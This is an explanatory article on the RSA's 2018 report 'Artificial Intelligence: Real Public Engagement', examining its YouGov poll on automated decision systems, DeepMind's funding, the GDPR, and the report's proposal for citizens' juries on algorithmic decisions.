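# The RSA report "Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement" (2018) and its poll on automated decisions

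## The RSA, DeepMind and automated decisions in Britain before the report

*Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement* is a report by the RSA, a British charity, about computer systems that help to make decisions about people and the say the public should have in their use. Brhmie Balaram, Tony Greenham and Jasmine Leonard wrote it, and the RSA published it on 31 May 2018. Its best-known part is a poll of 2,074 UK adults, which found little familiarity with most uses of these systems and majority opposition to their use in criminal justice and the workplace. The *Metro* newspaper presented the poll as a story about public fear. Its article, *British Public Fears the Day When "Computer Says No"* (Hamill, 2018), described worries about a culture in which machines settle important matters without regard to individual circumstances. The report's larger aim was for citizens to deliberate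 on the use of these systems, which means hearing evidence, questioning experts and weighing reasons before reaching conclusions.

The RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce) is more than 260 years old and had about 29,000 fellows in 2018. Its chief executive, Matthew Taylor, wanted to move deliberation from the margins of politics into ordinary democratic practice. In his foreword to the report, he wrote that citizens with the right support and balanced information "almost invariably demonstrate collective wisdom". His evidence for this strong claim was the RSA's Citizens' Economic Council, a group of citizens who worked through questions of economic policy in a project that ended in early 2018. Taylor credited the council with persuading the Bank of England to set up citizen panels to inform its regional advisers.

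The council became the model for the Forum for Ethical AI, the RSA programme that produced the report. The RSA announced the project in autumn 2017 together with DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. The original plan was for several citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice and in democratic debate. The announcement cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that an algorithm used by a county court in Florida was particularly likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future criminals. By May 2018 the plan had become a single jury on automated decisions in public bodies and private companies. The RSA wrote in its final account of the project, *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019), that it had chosen this subject in consultation with its advisers, mainly because such systems were spreading so widely.

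### What an automated decision system does

Balaram and colleagues define an automated decision system as a computer system that informs or makes a decision about an individual or a business. A simple statistical formula can qualify, even without AI. Other systems use machine learning, a form of AI in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Organisations were turning to machine learning because it often predicts better than older methods.

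A lender, for example, first decides what to predict, usually whether a borrower will default, and which facts about applicants to use. It then gives a machine-learning program records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and repayments. The program builds a model that links those facts to default. When someone new applies, the model turns her details into a prediction, such as an 8 per cent chance that she will default.

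A bank can use that figure to inform a decision or to make one automatically. At one bank, an analyst might read it alongside the rest of the applicant's file and then choose whether to lend. At another, the software might refuse everyone above 5 per cent and send the letter without any employee looking at the case. The system has then made the decision, although managers chose the threshold and the bank is still responsible for the result. Leonard suggested thinking of all these systems as "prediction engines", since they normally supply a prediction and a person normally acts on it. According to the report, full automation was rare in 2018.

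The difference matters for the law and for interpreting the poll, but it is less clear-cut than the example of the two banks suggests. An analyst with two minutes per file may follow the score nearly every time, which makes the human decision close to a formality. Balaram and colleagues point out that even a complete technical explanation of a model would not show how much weight the person gave to its output.

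British companies had used such systems for years in lending and recruitment. Public bodies were newer to them, and the report lists several at quite different stages:

- HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, was to use AI in its casework.
- The Behavioural Insights Team, which the report places in the Cabinet Office, was testing machine learning that rated schools and GP practices, to help decide which ones to inspect.
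- Kent Police used PredPol, a commercial forecasting tool, to predict where crime would cluster and so where to send patrols.
- Durham Constabulary was deploying its Harm Assessment Risk Tool to help officers decide whether to refer people they had arrested to Checkpoint, a programme meant to reduce reoffending.

The list is more mixed than the definition suggests, since Kent's forecasts were about places and the inspection ratings were about institutions. Durham's tool, which the RSA's jurors later discussed, comes closest to what most people would imagine if told that a computer helps to decide someone's fate. In 2018 there was therefore fairly little evidence that Britain was already automating serious decisions about individuals, and Balaram and colleagues based much of their case on the additional systems they expected in criminal justice and welfare. They wanted the public to help set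 the terms before those systems arrived.

### The Lords committee and the GDPR

On 16 April 2018, the day YouGov began its fieldwork for the RSA's poll, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some systems, such as those that rely on deep neural networks, whose many layers of connected units make their decisions hard to explain thoroughly. Few people would doubt that being refused a mortgage substantially affects a person's life, but it is much harder to say what explanation would satisfy the person refused. Balaram and colleagues wanted their jurors to work on that question.

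The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May, six days before the RSA published its report. Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. So the second bank in the example could keep using software to refuse loans if an exception applied, but a refused applicant could insist that a person review the decision. The article does not cover the first bank as long as its analyst has a real say.

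People also gained rights to information. Rebecca Williams, in InfoQ's *Can People Trust Algorithm Decisions*, pointed to three articles of the regulation that require, at the very least, that people be told when automated decision-making is taking place. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". There was disagreement over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute had argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no such right. The European data protection authorities' joint working party interpreted the regulation more generously in its guidance, which told organisations to explain clearly and simply how the process works.

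Balaram and colleagues made two criticisms of the regulation. The right in Article 22 might seldom apply, because few decisions are wholly automated. The regulation also set out what individuals could demand, but did not help organisations judge whether to use an automated system in a given setting. Balaram and colleagues thought this judgement depended on values as much as on expertise, and that citizens should help to make it, although a regulator or minister could do so alone.

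### Polls and deliberation

The public's answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked, as a study from the year before shows. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had commissioned the research firm Ipsos MORI to find out what people thought of machine learning. For Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), interviewers visited 978 people at home in January and February 2016. Only 9 per cent had heard of the term "machine learning", and 3 per cent felt they knew a great deal or a fair amount about it. Yet 89 per cent had heard of at least one of eight applications. Recognition ranged from 76 per cent for computers that understand speech to 30 per cent for computers that invest in the stock market. Respondents split evenly on whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

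The researchers then held weekend-long discussions in Birmingham and London and evening focus groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Participants wanted to know who stood to gain from a given use, what the motive was and how bad a mistake would be. They spent little time on how the technology worked. An Oxford group accepted that an algorithm might assess a mortgage application, but wanted a failed applicant to learn which criteria she had not met. The percentages from the doorstep interviews do not reflect that condition. Ipsos MORI acknowledged that, with awareness so low, many of its survey answers recorded first reactions, while the discussions gave people room to deliberate.

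A poll can estimate how opinion is spread across a whole population at one moment, including opinions people form on the spot because an interviewer has asked. It cannot establish what the public would conclude if it knew more. Deliberation can bring out what a few people come to think after learning about a subject, and their reasons, though a couple of dozen citizens are too few to establish what share of the country agrees with them.

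The RSA chose to hold a citizens' jury, in which a small and varied group hears expert witnesses over several days and answers a set question. It planned to recruit 25 to 30 people from across England and Wales and ask them, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" Jurors were to think on behalf of their community as well as themselves, and to look for a consensus or a compromise. Balaram and colleagues compared the group with a jury at a criminal trial, where people without legal training reach a verdict, and did not claim that it was statistically representative. The comparison somewhat overstates the citizens' jury's power, since a court must act on its jury's verdict, whereas the RSA could only publish its jurors' conclusions and invite companies and public bodies to respond. The report also includes a list of weaknesses by Diane Beddoes,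 who later led the jury's sessions, including the difficulty of framing the question and the evidence neutrally and the risk of bias in choosing so few people.

### DeepMind's money and the RSA's safeguards

Neutral framing is a bigger problem when the funder makes the technology under discussion. The money came from DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit that DeepMind had opened on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) promised that the unit would conduct and fund research into the effects of AI, to help technologists put ethics into practice and help society direct the technology. DeepMind also supported the Royal Society's *You and AI*, a series of public talks in 2018 that followed the machine-learning study. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* lists the RSA and the Royal Society as partners in public discussions and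 citizens' juries.

A reader commenting on the RSA's 2017 announcement asked how independent the project was of DeepMind and of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The RSA replied that its own team was running the project independently and that it would appoint an advisory board with no ties to either company. But in the announcement, the RSA had promised to "co-produce a series of events" with DeepMind.

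The board had nine members, including academics from Cambridge, Imperial College London and Queen Mary University of London, the policy director of the technology charity Doteveryone, an investor and the head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. None listed DeepMind as an employer. The chair was Simon Burall, then programme director of Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for public dialogue on science. By 2019 the RSA listed him as a senior associate of Involve, a public participation charity that had run three half-day roundtables with DeepMind in autumn 2018. This suggests that the British world of public engagement on AI was small and that much of it had dealings with the same company, but it is not a sign of improper influence.

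The RSA made the fullest statement on independence in 2019, after the work was over. It described DeepMind as the "commissioner" of the jury and said the company had played no part in devising or delivering it. This assurance is narrower than the word "independent" in the earlier reply, because a commissioner can still shape a project by choosing which kinds of work to pay for.

Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* found no indication in October 2017 that DeepMind's new ethics unit would examine the company's own conduct. That conduct was in question because DeepMind had received NHS patient data on a basis that *New Scientist* had reported to be "legally inappropriate". According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), the membership of the separate ethics board that Google had promised when it bought the company was still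 a mystery. A post on DeepMind's site (2018) acknowledged that the company's past attempts at engagement had met with "some criticism".

Broader criticism of industry funding came a year after the report. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology firms of "ethics washing", meaning that they paid for ethical debate to put off real regulation. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, examined grants to the Oxford Internet Institute and identified two papers on algorithmic accountability by Wachter and Mittelstadt that did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. The institute replied that outside money did not compromise its research, and that the pair had also written papers that acknowledged the funding and criticised the industry. The RSA report had cited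 an article by the same researchers for its reading of the GDPR, but by Williams's account the grants came after that article.

None of these critics discussed the RSA's project, and the comment under the announcement is the closest to a direct challenge. The poll's results were not flattering to the industry, which is slight evidence against bias. But evidence of public unease also strengthens the case for more public engagement, which DeepMind was paying for. The RSA's 2019 assurance was about the jury and did not mention the poll, but the report includes the full questionnaire at the back, so anyone can check the wording.

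## The YouGov poll of April 2018

YouGov ran the seven-question poll online on 16 and 17 April 2018. It surveyed 2,074 adults and weighted their answers to represent all UK adults, counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily.

The respondents came from YouGov's panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. YouGov uses a method it calls "active sampling", in which only panel members it has invited can take part in a poll. This keeps a campaign from filling a poll with its supporters, but the sample is not random, since nobody outside the panel can take part.

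Sixty per cent of the 2,074 respondents opposed the use of automated decision systems in criminal justice. The usual margin of error for a percentage from a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. Here that is 2.1 percentage points, so if YouGov had drawn its sample at random, the true figure would very probably lie between 58 and 62 per cent. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (2016) warns that this formula usually gives too small a margin, partly because weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others'. A common correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If c were 0.5, the margin would be 2.4 points. Balaram and colleagues do not report the spread of the weights, but no plausible correction would put the 60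 per cent majority in doubt.

Neither calculation accounts for possible differences between the panel's opinions and the public's. People who choose to answer surveys online may well know more about computers than other people of the same age and class. If so, the poll overstates how familiar the country was with these systems, and the weighting would not correct the error.

### Awareness and familiarity

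YouGov first defined AI as the use of machines that behave intelligently, then asked people which of eight uses they had known about before the survey. Most knew of self-driving cars (84 per cent), digital assistants (80 per cent) and the identification of people in photos or videos (61 per cent). Half knew that AI helps to detect fraudulent transactions, 46 per cent knew of online chatbots and 38 per cent knew of its use to save energy. Only 32 per cent ticked "automated decision systems", and 18 per cent ticked the discovery of new medicines. Balaram and colleagues concluded that awareness depends on how visible a use is in daily life or the media. Chatbots fit this explanation less well, and Balaram's team suggested that people cannot always tell when they are messaging one. Among people aged 18 to 24, 72 per cent knew of chatbots, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

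In the second question, YouGov asked how familiar people had been with "the idea of automated decision systems being used to aid" seven kinds of decision. This time it first explained that AI was increasingly automating human decisions by analysing data and generating predictions, and gave an example of each kind. Familiarity ranged from 9 per cent for criminal justice to 49 per cent for the content and advertisements people see online.

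In the report's summary, Balaram and colleagues compare the answers to the two questions. They write that 32 per cent of people were aware of AI being used for decision-making in general, and that this "drops to" 14 per cent for the workplace and 9 per cent for criminal justice. The RSA repeated the comparison in a 2019 press release. But the two sets of figures are not comparable. If they were, awareness would rise from 32 per cent in general to 40 per cent for financial services and 49 per cent for online content, and more people would know of one kind of automated decision system than of such systems at all. Most likely, many people did not recognise the term, which YouGov listed in the first question without a definition or an example, but recognised the systems once the second question mentioned loans and Facebook newsfeeds.

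The 2019 release stated that only 14 per cent of the public were aware that automated decision systems "are being used in hiring processes", but the question was about familiarity with the idea, not knowledge of its use. Some of these uses also barely existed in Britain. The report's list of British public bodies that were using or testing such systems contained nothing on immigration or benefit claims, so someone who had never heard of a computer helping to decide who may enter the country was not necessarily uninformed.

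### Support and opposition

YouGov then asked to what extent people would support or oppose using these systems to aid each of the same seven kinds of decision. The table combines these answers with those on familiarity.

| Kind of decision (example given to respondents) | Familiar, % | Support, % | Oppose, % | Neither, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice (granting bail or recommending rehabilitation) | 9 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
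| Workplace (whom to hire and promote) | 14 | 11 | 60 | 20 |
| Immigration (whether to let someone into a country) | 14 | 16 | 54 | 19 |
| Social support (granting unemployment, disability or housing benefits) | 19 | 17 | 52 | 21 |
| Healthcare (what treatments to prescribe) | 19 | 20 | 48 | 23 |
| Financial services (providing a loan or insurance) | 40 | 27 | 35 | 28 |
| Online content and advertisements (what appears in a Facebook newsfeed) | 49 | 26 | 28 | 36 |

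None of the seven uses had more supporters than opponents, although opinion on online content was about even. Majorities opposed four of the uses, and just under half of people opposed the use in healthcare. Balaram and colleagues described people as either supportive of or indifferent to the systems in finance, which is generous given that opponents outnumbered supporters by 8 points.

Some press accounts differ from these figures. The technology site Verdict put familiarity at 15 per cent for the workplace and 18 per cent for healthcare, each one percentage point away from the report's chart. Verdict also wrote that more than half of respondents opposed every use except healthcare and financial services, but only 28 per cent opposed the use for online content. The SBS wire story *Report reveals fears of 'unfeeling' robots* gave opposition in financial services as 48 per cent, when it was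 35 per cent.

The word "aid" is easy to overlook. In its introduction, YouGov told respondents that full automation was rare and that most of the systems informed human decisions, so the 60 per cent were objecting to a computer that helps a court or an employer. SBS described them as opposing "automated decision-making by computers", which sounds more like a computer deciding alone. Some respondents may have been thinking of that possibility, though, because YouGov ended the introduction by saying that AI could "further reduce the need for human judgement".

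The workplace item also covered two decisions, hiring and promotion. The British Polling Council, in *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023), warns against double-barrelled questions because nobody can tell which part an answer refers to. A respondent who would let software sift job applications but not choose who gets promoted had to give a single answer. The RSA's 2019 release nevertheless reported 60 per cent opposition to the systems "in recruitment". The distinction mattered to the RSA's own jurors, who later treated hiring and promotion differently. The criminal justice item has the same weakness, because it combined keeping a defendant in jail before trial with the much less serious decision to recommend a rehabilitation course.

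Most of those who opposed automated decisions in criminal justice had not been familiar with the idea. Only 9 per cent of adults were familiar with it and 60 per cent opposed it, so at least 51 per cent must have opposed it without that familiarity. They were reacting to a few lines of explanation and an example about bail. Their reactions are still opinions, since a sensible person can object to software in bail hearings without having read about it.

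### Does familiarity lead to support?

Balaram and colleagues noticed that people seemed less likely to support uses they were less familiar with. Across the seven uses, the percentages for familiarity and support are strongly correlated, at about 0.92, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. This correlation does not by itself show that more people would support these systems if more knew about them.

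However, the correlation is across seven kinds of decision, which differ in more than how well known they are. People may know about newsfeeds because they scroll through them every day, and tolerate automation there because a mistake does little harm. A bail decision can put someone in jail, and making people more familiar with bail software would not change that.

Overall percentages also don't show who gave which answers. The sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), showed how badly they can mislead. Across nine regions of the United States in 1930, the percentage of residents who were black had a correlation of 0.946 with the percentage who were illiterate, but among individuals the correlation between race and illiteracy was only 0.203. For immigration, even the direction changed, because immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate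 than people born in the country, but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

The poll's percentages do not show whether the people familiar with a use were the ones who supported it. Robinson's regional figures had a similar limit, although the parallel is not exact because the poll asked one set of people about seven uses. For online content, 49 per cent were familiar with the use and 26 per cent supported it, so at least 23 per cent of adults knew of it but did not support it, which is nearly half of those who knew of it.

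Comparing groups of respondents gives somewhat better evidence of a link between familiarity and support, because each comparison covers a single use of automated decisions. Among people aged 18 to 24, 71 per cent were familiar with automated decisions about online content and 45 per cent supported them, compared with 36 and 20 per cent of those aged 55 and over. In financial services, there was a smaller gap between social grades ABC1 (broadly, households in professional and office jobs) and C2DE (broadly, those in manual work or out of work). In ABC1, 45 per cent were familiar with the systems and 31 per cent supported them, compared with 33 and 22 per cent in C2DE.

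These subgroup figures are less precise than the totals. If about one respondent in nine was aged 18 to 24, the margin of error on their 45 per cent would be roughly 6 points even for a random sample, though the gap between young and old is far too wide to be due to sampling error. The harder problem is that young people differ from older people in many ways that could affect both answers, such as how much time they spend on social media. Balaram and colleagues suggested that better-off people may expect to gain more from new technology, and speculated that more equal societies might therefore be better placed to benefit from AI. A gap of 9 points in support for automated lending decisions is weak evidence for that.

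Research on individuals gives little reason to expect a large effect. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed a survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found that those who knew more about science viewed it more favourably nearly everywhere. The link was weak, however, at about 0.16 on a standardised scale, and they also cite studies of contested subjects in which it disappeared or reversed.

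Balaram and colleagues cautioned that support "does not increase in line with the degree of familiarity". Between criminal justice and online content, familiarity rises by 40 points and support by only 14. The RSA was less careful in 2019, when it listed the figures for awareness and opposition and concluded that a programme of public engagement "could improve these numbers significantly". A single poll of people whom nobody had tried to inform cannot show this, though it may be true. Balaram and colleagues had a better test in mind, which was to survey the members of their citizens' jury to see what difference an informed discussion had made.

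### Concerns and hopes

YouGov next listed six possible problems and asked people to choose up to two that concerned them most. The most common choice, at 61 per cent, was that AI lacks the empathy or compassion to make important decisions about individuals and communities. Thirty-one per cent chose the loss of human responsibility and accountability, 26 per cent a lack of oversight or regulation, 22 per cent the loss of jobs and 18 per cent the reinforcement of existing biases. The least common choice, at 13 per cent, was that it is not always clear how AI reaches a decision. Six per cent were not particularly concerned about any problem.

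Respondents could choose only two concerns, so the low figures do not indicate indifference. Someone very worried about bias would have left it out if a lack of empathy and accountability worried them more. SBS reported that people feared unfeeling decisions more than robots taking their jobs, but the poll option covered only jobs lost to automated decision-making, a small part of what people usually mean by robots taking jobs.

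The empathy option also describes AI as making decisions, although the introduction had just repeated that most systems only inform them. A judge who reads a risk score can still show compassion. So the 61 per cent may have been worried about a kind of system that was rare at the time, or may have doubted that the person in charge would have much influence after a computer had given an answer. Balaram and colleagues used this result to explain the opposition in criminal justice and the workplace. That is plausible, but YouGov asked about concerns only in general, so nobody knows whether people who opposed automated help with bail decisions were thinking about empathy, bias or something else.

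The question about benefits had the same form. Thirty-one per cent looked forward to more accurate and consistent decisions, and 23 per cent to greater efficiency that would save governments and companies money. Nineteen per cent hoped for less bias and inequality, almost the same share as feared more of it. Sixteen per cent chose greater transparency from organisations, and 13 per cent chose less stressed and more productive workers. Only 6 per cent chose the claim that AI decides better because it has no emotions to cloud its judgement; the most common fear also concerned this lack of emotion. Thirty per cent were not looking forward to anything in particular, rising to 41 per cent among people aged 55 and over.

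### What would raise support

The sixth question matters most to the report's argument. YouGov asked which measures, if any, would increase people's overall support for automated decision systems, and let them choose as many as they liked.

| Measure | Chosen by, % |
|---|---|
| A right to request an explanation of the organisational process behind a decision | 36 |
| Penalties for organisations that fail to monitor or audit their systems properly | 33 |
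| Common principles for all automated decision systems | 26 |
| More public engagement by government and corporations | 24 |
| Using the technology only if it can be explained to a layperson | 20 |
| Monitoring and auditing frameworks that each sector develops for itself | 17 |
| Other | 1 |
| Nothing in particular | 29 |
| Don't know | 12 |

Public engagement, the report's main proposal, came fourth. The 2-point gap between it and common principles is too small to mean much, but engagement was clearly less popular than a right to an explanation or penalties. Balaram and colleagues discussed the figures for those two measures in their text, along with the 20 per cent and the 29 per cent. The figure for engagement appears only in their chart.

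This only partly weakens their case, because they mainly argued that citizens ought to have a say in how organisations use these systems. Someone can agree with that without expecting it to make her like the systems more. The option was also vague. It referred to government and corporations engaging the public "more", which could mean a leaflet or an online consultation, and did not describe a citizens' jury. But Balaram and colleagues also argued that people would need to be engaged early and more deeply if they were to unite in favour of innovations such as AI. The poll gives that claim only modest support, since about three-quarters of respondents did not choose engagement even when they could tick every option.

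The two most popular measures would give people a right or punish organisations that broke the rules, while letting each sector develop its own framework was the least popular of the six. This suggests that respondents cared about an outside check. But the percentages are a poor measure of how much anyone's support would change. Someone who went from strong to mild opposition could truthfully report an increase in support, and people are often poor judges of how they would react to a policy that does not exist.

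Balaram and colleagues concluded from this question that citizens want technical explanations less than explanations of how an organisation makes its decisions and who is accountable for them. They based this on the 36 per cent who chose the right to an explanation and the 20 per cent who chose use only if a layperson could understand the technology. But the two options differ in more than the kind of explanation. The right would let an individual ask for an explanation while leaving the organisation free to use any system. The layperson option would prohibit every system that a layperson could not understand, including perhaps a very accurate one for choosing cancer treatments. A respondent could want a technical explanation of her own case and still reject such a ban. A fair comparison would have offered two rights, one to an explanation of the organisation's procedure and one to an explanation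 of how the system reached its prediction.

Their conclusion may still be right. The small share who worried that AI's reasoning is unclear supports it, and so do Ipsos MORI's earlier discussion groups. But neither option in the poll quite offered the explanation the Oxford group had wanted for a failed mortgage applicant. That explanation would cover her particular result, and she could understand it without knowing the mathematics or the bank's internal procedures.

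### Comfort with full automation

Only the last question in the poll was about full automation. YouGov asked how comfortable people were with the idea that, as automated systems become more accurate and consistent, "more decisions can be fully automated without human intervention required". Twenty-six per cent were very comfortable (3 per cent) or fairly comfortable (23 per cent), while 64 per cent were not very comfortable (38 per cent) or not at all comfortable (26 per cent). Nine per cent did not know.

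The premise favours the technology, which makes the discomfort more striking. It also makes the answers harder to interpret, because the statement combines a forecast with a practice. Some respondents may have accepted that the systems would improve and still wanted a human to decide, while others may have been uncomfortable because they did not believe the forecast. When Balaram and colleagues presented the result, they explained that people would still monitor and audit fully automated systems. The question did not mention this, and some respondents might have been more comfortable if it had.

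YouGov did not ask about comfort with each kind of decision separately, so the 64 per cent is not a figure for courts or hospitals. Respondents may have had anything from bail to Facebook advertisements in mind. Comparing the figure with the 60 per cent who opposed automated help in criminal justice also does not show how much difference taking the human out of the decision made to people. To find that out, YouGov would have had to ask about the same decision twice, once with a judge making it and once without.

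## The report of May 2018, its recommendations and its reception

Balaram and colleagues argued that the public should help decide how organisations use automated decision systems. The unease that YouGov found was one of their premises, but most of their reasons do not depend on the poll.

### Why citizens should deliberate

The argument starts from the idea that decisions about people involve values on which people disagree. As evidence, Balaram and colleagues cited the academic Virginia Eubanks, who had studied how American agencies used computers to decide who qualified for welfare, allocate social housing and assess the risk of child abuse. She found that some of these systems further disadvantaged people already among the most vulnerable, and that it was often unclear how far a prediction had influenced the official in charge. In her view, the systems gave officials the "ethical distance"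 they needed to make inhuman choices, such as who goes hungry and who stays homeless.

Balaram and colleagues thought that more accurate predictions would not settle such choices. Durham police, for example, trained their Harm Assessment Risk Tool on 104,000 custody records to predict whether a suspect would commit further crimes within two years. According to Verdict, the tool used 34 kinds of data, including age, gender and postcode. Critics objected that the postcodes could lead officers to see people from poor areas as more criminal, and the force was changing that part of the tool. Even if postcodes made the predictions more accurate, many people would think it wrong to use them.

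Sometimes the conflict between values is mathematical. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who would commit another crime if released on bail, and tests it on defendants from two neighbourhoods. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 350 | 140 |
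| Flagged, but would not reoffend | 150 | 60 |

In both neighbourhoods, 70 per cent of the tool's flags are right, and it catches 70 per cent of the people who would reoffend. By these measures it treats the neighbourhoods equally. But among defendants who would not reoffend, it wrongly flags 30 per cent in A (150 of 500) and only 7.5 per cent in B (60 of 800).

The share wrongly flagged equals t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p), where t is the share of reoffenders the tool catches, v is the share of its flags that are right and p is the neighbourhood's reoffending rate. If t and v are the same in both places but p differs, the share wrongly flagged must differ, unless the flags are never wrong. The court could set a stricter threshold for flagging people in A, but a flag would then mean something different in each neighbourhood. Someone has to make a moral decision about which kind of equality matters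 more. Accuracy still matters, because a tool whose flags are usually wrong is unfair to most of the people it flags.

Balaram and colleagues warned that people who feel victimised by a technology may resist it, even if they lose its benefits. They suggested that part of the problem was a feeling of having no control, along with distrust of the people in charge, for which they cited the Hansard Society's annual audit of political engagement. They also acknowledged that public doubts had not yet seriously held back companies or governments. In a blog post published with the report, *The Ethics of Ceding More Power To Machines*, Balaram (2018) wrote that the core of people's fears was a perception that society was ceding too much power to AI, "regardless of the reality".

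Balaram and colleagues therefore concluded that citizens should deliberate early, while organisations can still change their plans. They contrasted this with ordinary consultation. Peter MacLeod, who founded the Canadian engagement firm Mass LBP, had complained that officials tend to call public meetings after something has gone wrong, or to explain a decision they have already made.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Parliament also settles disputes about values, and voters can remove its members. Balaram and colleagues considered a model in which companies or the state drive innovation on their own, but rejected it mainly by appealing to the RSA's ethos and to the principle that a liberal democracy should make such decisions with the public. A better reason would be that voters cannot use a general election to express a view on something as specific as the error rates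 of a bail tool.

### Ethical AI and its limits

Under the report's working definition, ethical AI is "designed and implemented based on the public's values", and citizens and experts must have articulated those values in a "deliberative and inclusive dialogue". Balaram and colleagues wanted these values to come before short-term profit and thought such a dialogue was the most effective way to identify them.

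Taken literally, the definition would mean that a hospital's safe and popular scheduling program was not ethical AI until citizens had discussed it. A dialogue could also endorse something cruel or prejudiced. Balaram and colleagues addressed this second problem in an endnote, writing that human rights and the rule of law set the boundaries of public dialogue. Jurors could therefore debate how much weight a judge should give to a risk score, but they could not authorise a court to jail people without a hearing. This limit is sensible, but it means that some of what makes AI ethical does not come from the dialogue.

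### Society in the loop

Balaram and colleagues took their model of public control from Iyad Rahwan, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, extended the older engineering idea of a human in the loop, a person who supervises an automated system and can correct its mistakes. For example, if a typing error in a date of birth leads a credit-scoring system to reject an adult as too young, an employee might spot the mistake from the applicant's photograph. The person can also be held responsible for any harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

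According to Rahwan, this arrangement works when everyone agrees on the goal. Passengers all want the plane to land safely, so a pilot can supervise the autopilot on their behalf. But a single supervisor cannot settle what millions of self-driving cars should do when a design that protects passengers puts pedestrians at greater risk. Society has to agree on how to trade one value against another, and on who gains and who loses. Rahwan summarised his proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society in the loop and HITL for human in the loop. Society's role would be more like giving public feedback on laws and regulations than reviewing individual decisions.

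He and his co-authors had built an online survey about dilemmas facing self-driving cars, which had collected more than 30 million decisions. He also considered crowdsourcing, the analysis of social media and mathematical methods for combining preferences. He proposed that auditors check whether systems complied with society's wishes by testing how an algorithm behaves, for example by giving a recruitment system sample applications. He did not discuss citizens' juries. The RSA added deliberation, which Balaram and colleagues called "an essential component" of an effective system.

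Rahwan took seriously the American journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that ordinary people cannot know enough to direct policy on every subject. He replied that the public also shapes moral norms, which experts cannot dictate. A citizens' jury fits this division of labour fairly well, because witnesses can supply the facts and jurors can judge what matters, but it involves far fewer people than Rahwan's survey.

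To apply the idea to organisations, Balaram and colleagues divided the setting of a decision into three tiers:

- The decision taker is the person or machine that makes the decision. A human decision taker brings skills, values and incentives to it.
- The institution is accountable for the decision. Its goals, culture and rules influence the decision taker, and it may provide training, manuals or software.
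- Society surrounds both with laws, moral beliefs and a greater or lesser degree of trust.

An institution can use AI to help a human decision-maker or to replace one. Either way, people still run the institution, so some human is always in the loop, though their role may be poorly defined. "Society in the loop" would connect the institution to the public. Balaram and colleagues thought this connection was the least developed and therefore the most urgent to build.

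### Three topics for deliberation

Balaram and colleagues proposed that citizens discuss transparency, accountability and fairness. Under transparency, they distinguished a black box system, where nobody can follow how the computer reaches its prediction, from a black box process, where outsiders cannot find out how the organisation reaches its decision. For example, a court might use a simple points formula that anyone could read but refuse to disclose how its judges used the scores. Or it might use a neural network that nobody can follow but publish its rules for judges, the data behind the model and the results of every audit.

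The distinction was relevant to a current dispute over black box systems. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, had recommended that core public agencies in fields such as criminal justice and welfare stop using them. Balaram and colleagues suggested that an explanation of the process might sometimes be enough, because an auditor can check a system's data and the accuracy of its predictions without understanding its inner workings. Such an audit can show whether a bail tool works in general, but it is much less helpful to a defendant who wants to know why she was rated high-risk and whether the rating rests on a mistake. The jurors were also to consider whether a company's trade secrets should ever outweigh a person's wish to know.

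The discussion of accountability was to cover what people could do with an explanation, including whether it would give them enough grounds to challenge a decision. Jurors discussing fairness might consider whether a system benefits the organisation more than the people it is used to judge. Balaram and colleagues cited a survey by Nina Grgić-Hlača and others on which facts about a person an algorithm may fairly use. Respondents often disagreed, but mainly over factual matters such as whether information was reliable or relevant. This supports the case for juries, which hear evidence on such matters, but it also suggests that disputes about fairness are less purely about values than the rest of the argument implies.

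### A jury inside an impact assessment

The main recommendation builds on algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public body publishes a review of a system's likely effects and invites comments. AI Now had designed a five-stage version in 2018, drawing on environmental and human rights assessments, to help communities decide whether and where a system was acceptable. Michael Karlin, an official at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, had drafted a questionnaire on how a proposed system would affect society and how much judgement officials would delegate to it.

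Balaram and colleagues wanted British public bodies to go beyond the usual consultation during the comment period. For significant or controversial systems, such as those with a high impact, they recommended a long deliberation by a citizens' jury or a similar group called a citizens' reference panel. The citizens could then publish a statement explaining why they accepted the system, or under what conditions, if any, they would.

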